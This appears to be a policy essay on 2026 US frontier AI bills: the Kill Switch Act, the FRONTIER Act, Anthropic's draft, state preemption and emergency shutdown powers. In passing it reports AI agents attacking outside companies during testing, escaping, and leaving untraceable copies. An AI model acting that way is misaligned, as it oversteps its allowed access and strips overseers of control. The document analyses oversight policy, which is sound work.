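Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It revives the shutdown requirement that California's legislators dropped after the veto of *SB 1047*.

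Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that this means a model carrying out a risky action its developer didn't intend. The definition seems to cover both the Hugging Face attack and the overnight agent, even though neither injured anyone. How much it covers would depend largely on what counts as "risky", since models often do small things their developers didn't intend.

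A shutdown order wouldn't stop copies that nobody can find, such as the overnight agent's, but the requirement would still be useful if it made companies keep track of their models beforehand.

The two House bills could conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile this restriction with Homeland Security's power.

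Lieu has since won a place in the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair. He wants Congress to pass his bill before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override, or preempt, some state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets.

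State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. General laws would stay in force, so the California Attorney General could presumably continue his suit against OpenAI. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act could leave a period without rules. Its ban on state laws would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies might have no duty to report an escape to state or federal government until July. Legislators could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

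The July bill puts no time limit on preemption, unlike an earlier draft by the same two sponsors, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it doesn't clearly stop a state from requiring companies to monitor or contain their models, because neither duty clearly fits the three areas. California might therefore lose its incident reports but keep the power to require the monitoring that OpenAI requested.

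The state laws remain in force for now. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that states kept passing AI laws after President Trump warned them not to. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If EPIC is right, preemption depends on Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

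### Which parts would be premature

Narayanan and Kapoor's three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention give a way to test the charge.

| Provision | Restricts activity before harm? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses the normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (OpenAI) | Barely | No | No |
| Incident reports and verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Barely | No | No |
| Emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | Partly, since users lose the model | Partly |
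| Court orders (Anthropic) | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shutdown orders (Kill Switch Act) | Partly, since the model must already have acted | Partly | Depends on the emergency procedure |

The emergency orders partly have the third mark because, until the Secretary issued a final order, a company could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds. It could get a hearing, but officials from the same department would decide the outcome. A mistaken order could therefore keep a safe model out of use for weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the matter would go to court first, which avoids this problem but might take too long if a model was already escaping.

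Requirements for monitoring, incident reports and verifiers' assessments mainly provide information. If loss of control turned out to be a minor risk, companies would have wasted some money and legislators could drop the requirements. The objection that they are premature is therefore weak, especially since advocates of light-touch rules also want better evidence.

Ball also worries that early rules could lock in a bad practice. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, since officials would review the minimum standards every year and revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. A monitoring law could have this problem if it required companies to read a model's written reasoning, because models increasingly work things out without writing them down. OpenAI's request specifies what conduct to monitor but, as reported, doesn't prescribe a method.

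Preemption is harder to undo. If states can't try different rules, only federal officials can find out what works. Anthropic's draft combines preemption with a ban on new federal standards, so Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the rules. The draft is therefore the most rigid of the four proposals, even though it requires less of companies than the FRONTIER Act does. That rigidity should trouble anyone who shares Ball's fear of path dependency.

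Other proposals would restrict how companies use AI to improve AI. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, objects that legislators must first define self-improvement. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether a company would break a ban by letting a coding agent improve its training software, or by letting the agent run experiments and choose the best results.

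This is a strong objection to a general ban, and it also applies to Amodei's proposed pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. None of the other proposals here depends on such a definition. Legislators could avoid the problem by regulating a specific permission. For example, they could require a new assessment before a company lets an agent start training runs without human approval. That would cover the February decision in the earlier unreleased-model example, although companies might look for ways around a rule that covers a single permission.

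### Whether 2026 supplied the evidence

Light-touch advocates said they would support stronger rules if the evidence justified them. The July incidents showed that models can attack outside companies while still in testing, that developers can miss these attacks for days, and that California's reporting rules may not cover them. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Lorica, another internal OpenAI model got limited internet access in September because of a mistake in its network settings. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

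This is good evidence for monitoring, reporting and outside checks, but weaker evidence for emergency powers, because in July OpenAI could still switch its agents off. The case for emergency powers depends partly on predicting where the trend is heading, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of forecast.

OpenAI has changed its position more than any other company. It fought *SB 1047* and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, already supported independent audits and a federal law on July 15, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public. But he warned states against "policy creep" and said they shouldn't have to manage major national security risks. By September he was calling for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or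 stop. OpenAI had also reconsidered some state bills it hadn't endorsed, citing the recent jump in capabilities.

Fathom's position has also changed. It sponsored California's voluntary certification bill and has since welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The Act would therefore require a version of the private oversight that Ball designed to be optional.

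Others have changed their positions less. Lorica is still cautious about new regulation and would normally rely on existing laws for each industry. But he supports concrete security requirements, monitoring for unauthorized agent activity, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and real access to those models for evaluators. Kapoor and Narayanan still regard AI as a normal technology after the summer's incidents. Sacks attacked Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the power to stop a model, and much less about whether outsiders should know what companies are doing.

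### Intervention without a settled law

The US government has restricted AI models in 2026 even though Congress hasn't given it a specific power to do so. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

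Lehane acknowledged in July that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework, and he expected the framework by early August. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

People who distrust state power may worry that if officials can remove a company's best models for almost three weeks under a law written for exports, they might be tempted to go further under one written for AI. Charles (2026) makes this kind of argument in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* against the Kill Switch Act, which he thinks would let the government shut AI down on a whim. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft makes blocking a model so hard because of how a "capricious executive branch" treated the company.

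The same events also show the drawback of having no settled rules. Officials intervened even without a law like the FRONTIER Act, and companies had no published standard to try to meet. The Act would require written reasons, time limits and reports to Congress, and a company could sue to stop a restriction that bypassed the procedure. Its emergency orders would bypass less of the normal process than the June withdrawal did.

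The protection might be incomplete, because it applies only when an imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the officials' reason for restricting a model. If they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, they could perhaps still use export controls. Legislators who want to prevent a repeat of June would need to cover export control laws too.

### Whether large developers are protecting themselves

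Regulation requested by a leading company may put its smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, makes this point about OpenAI's request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He says that extra staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews would slow smaller developers and give established ones a "moat". OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". It has since said that stronger safeguards for its own training and testing came at "great cost".

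The charge is weaker if the rules apply only to the biggest companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies that spent at least $10 billion over three years would need a licensed verifier. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin says this would spare startups. The bill's middle tier would still burden some companies that compete with OpenAI but earn far less.

Companies' self-interest may show more in what they leave out. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers the Hugging Face attack, which the public already knew about, but not an escape that harms no outsider. Anthropic's draft would shield the company from state orders while letting evaluators certify themselves. A large developer could gain more from weak federal rules that override stricter state ones than from any burden on its rivals.

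OpenAI's request also brought it some good publicity. The Next Web quotes a Business Insider journalist who cynically suggested that the company gets to describe its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers.

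Whether a proposal would work doesn't depend on the motives of the company behind it. Monitoring during tests could have shortened the July attack regardless of who proposed the monitoring, and self-certified evaluators would be a weak check even if Anthropic's intentions were good. Legislators can limit the advantage to large companies by scaling duties to spending and by having officials, rather than developers, set the standards.
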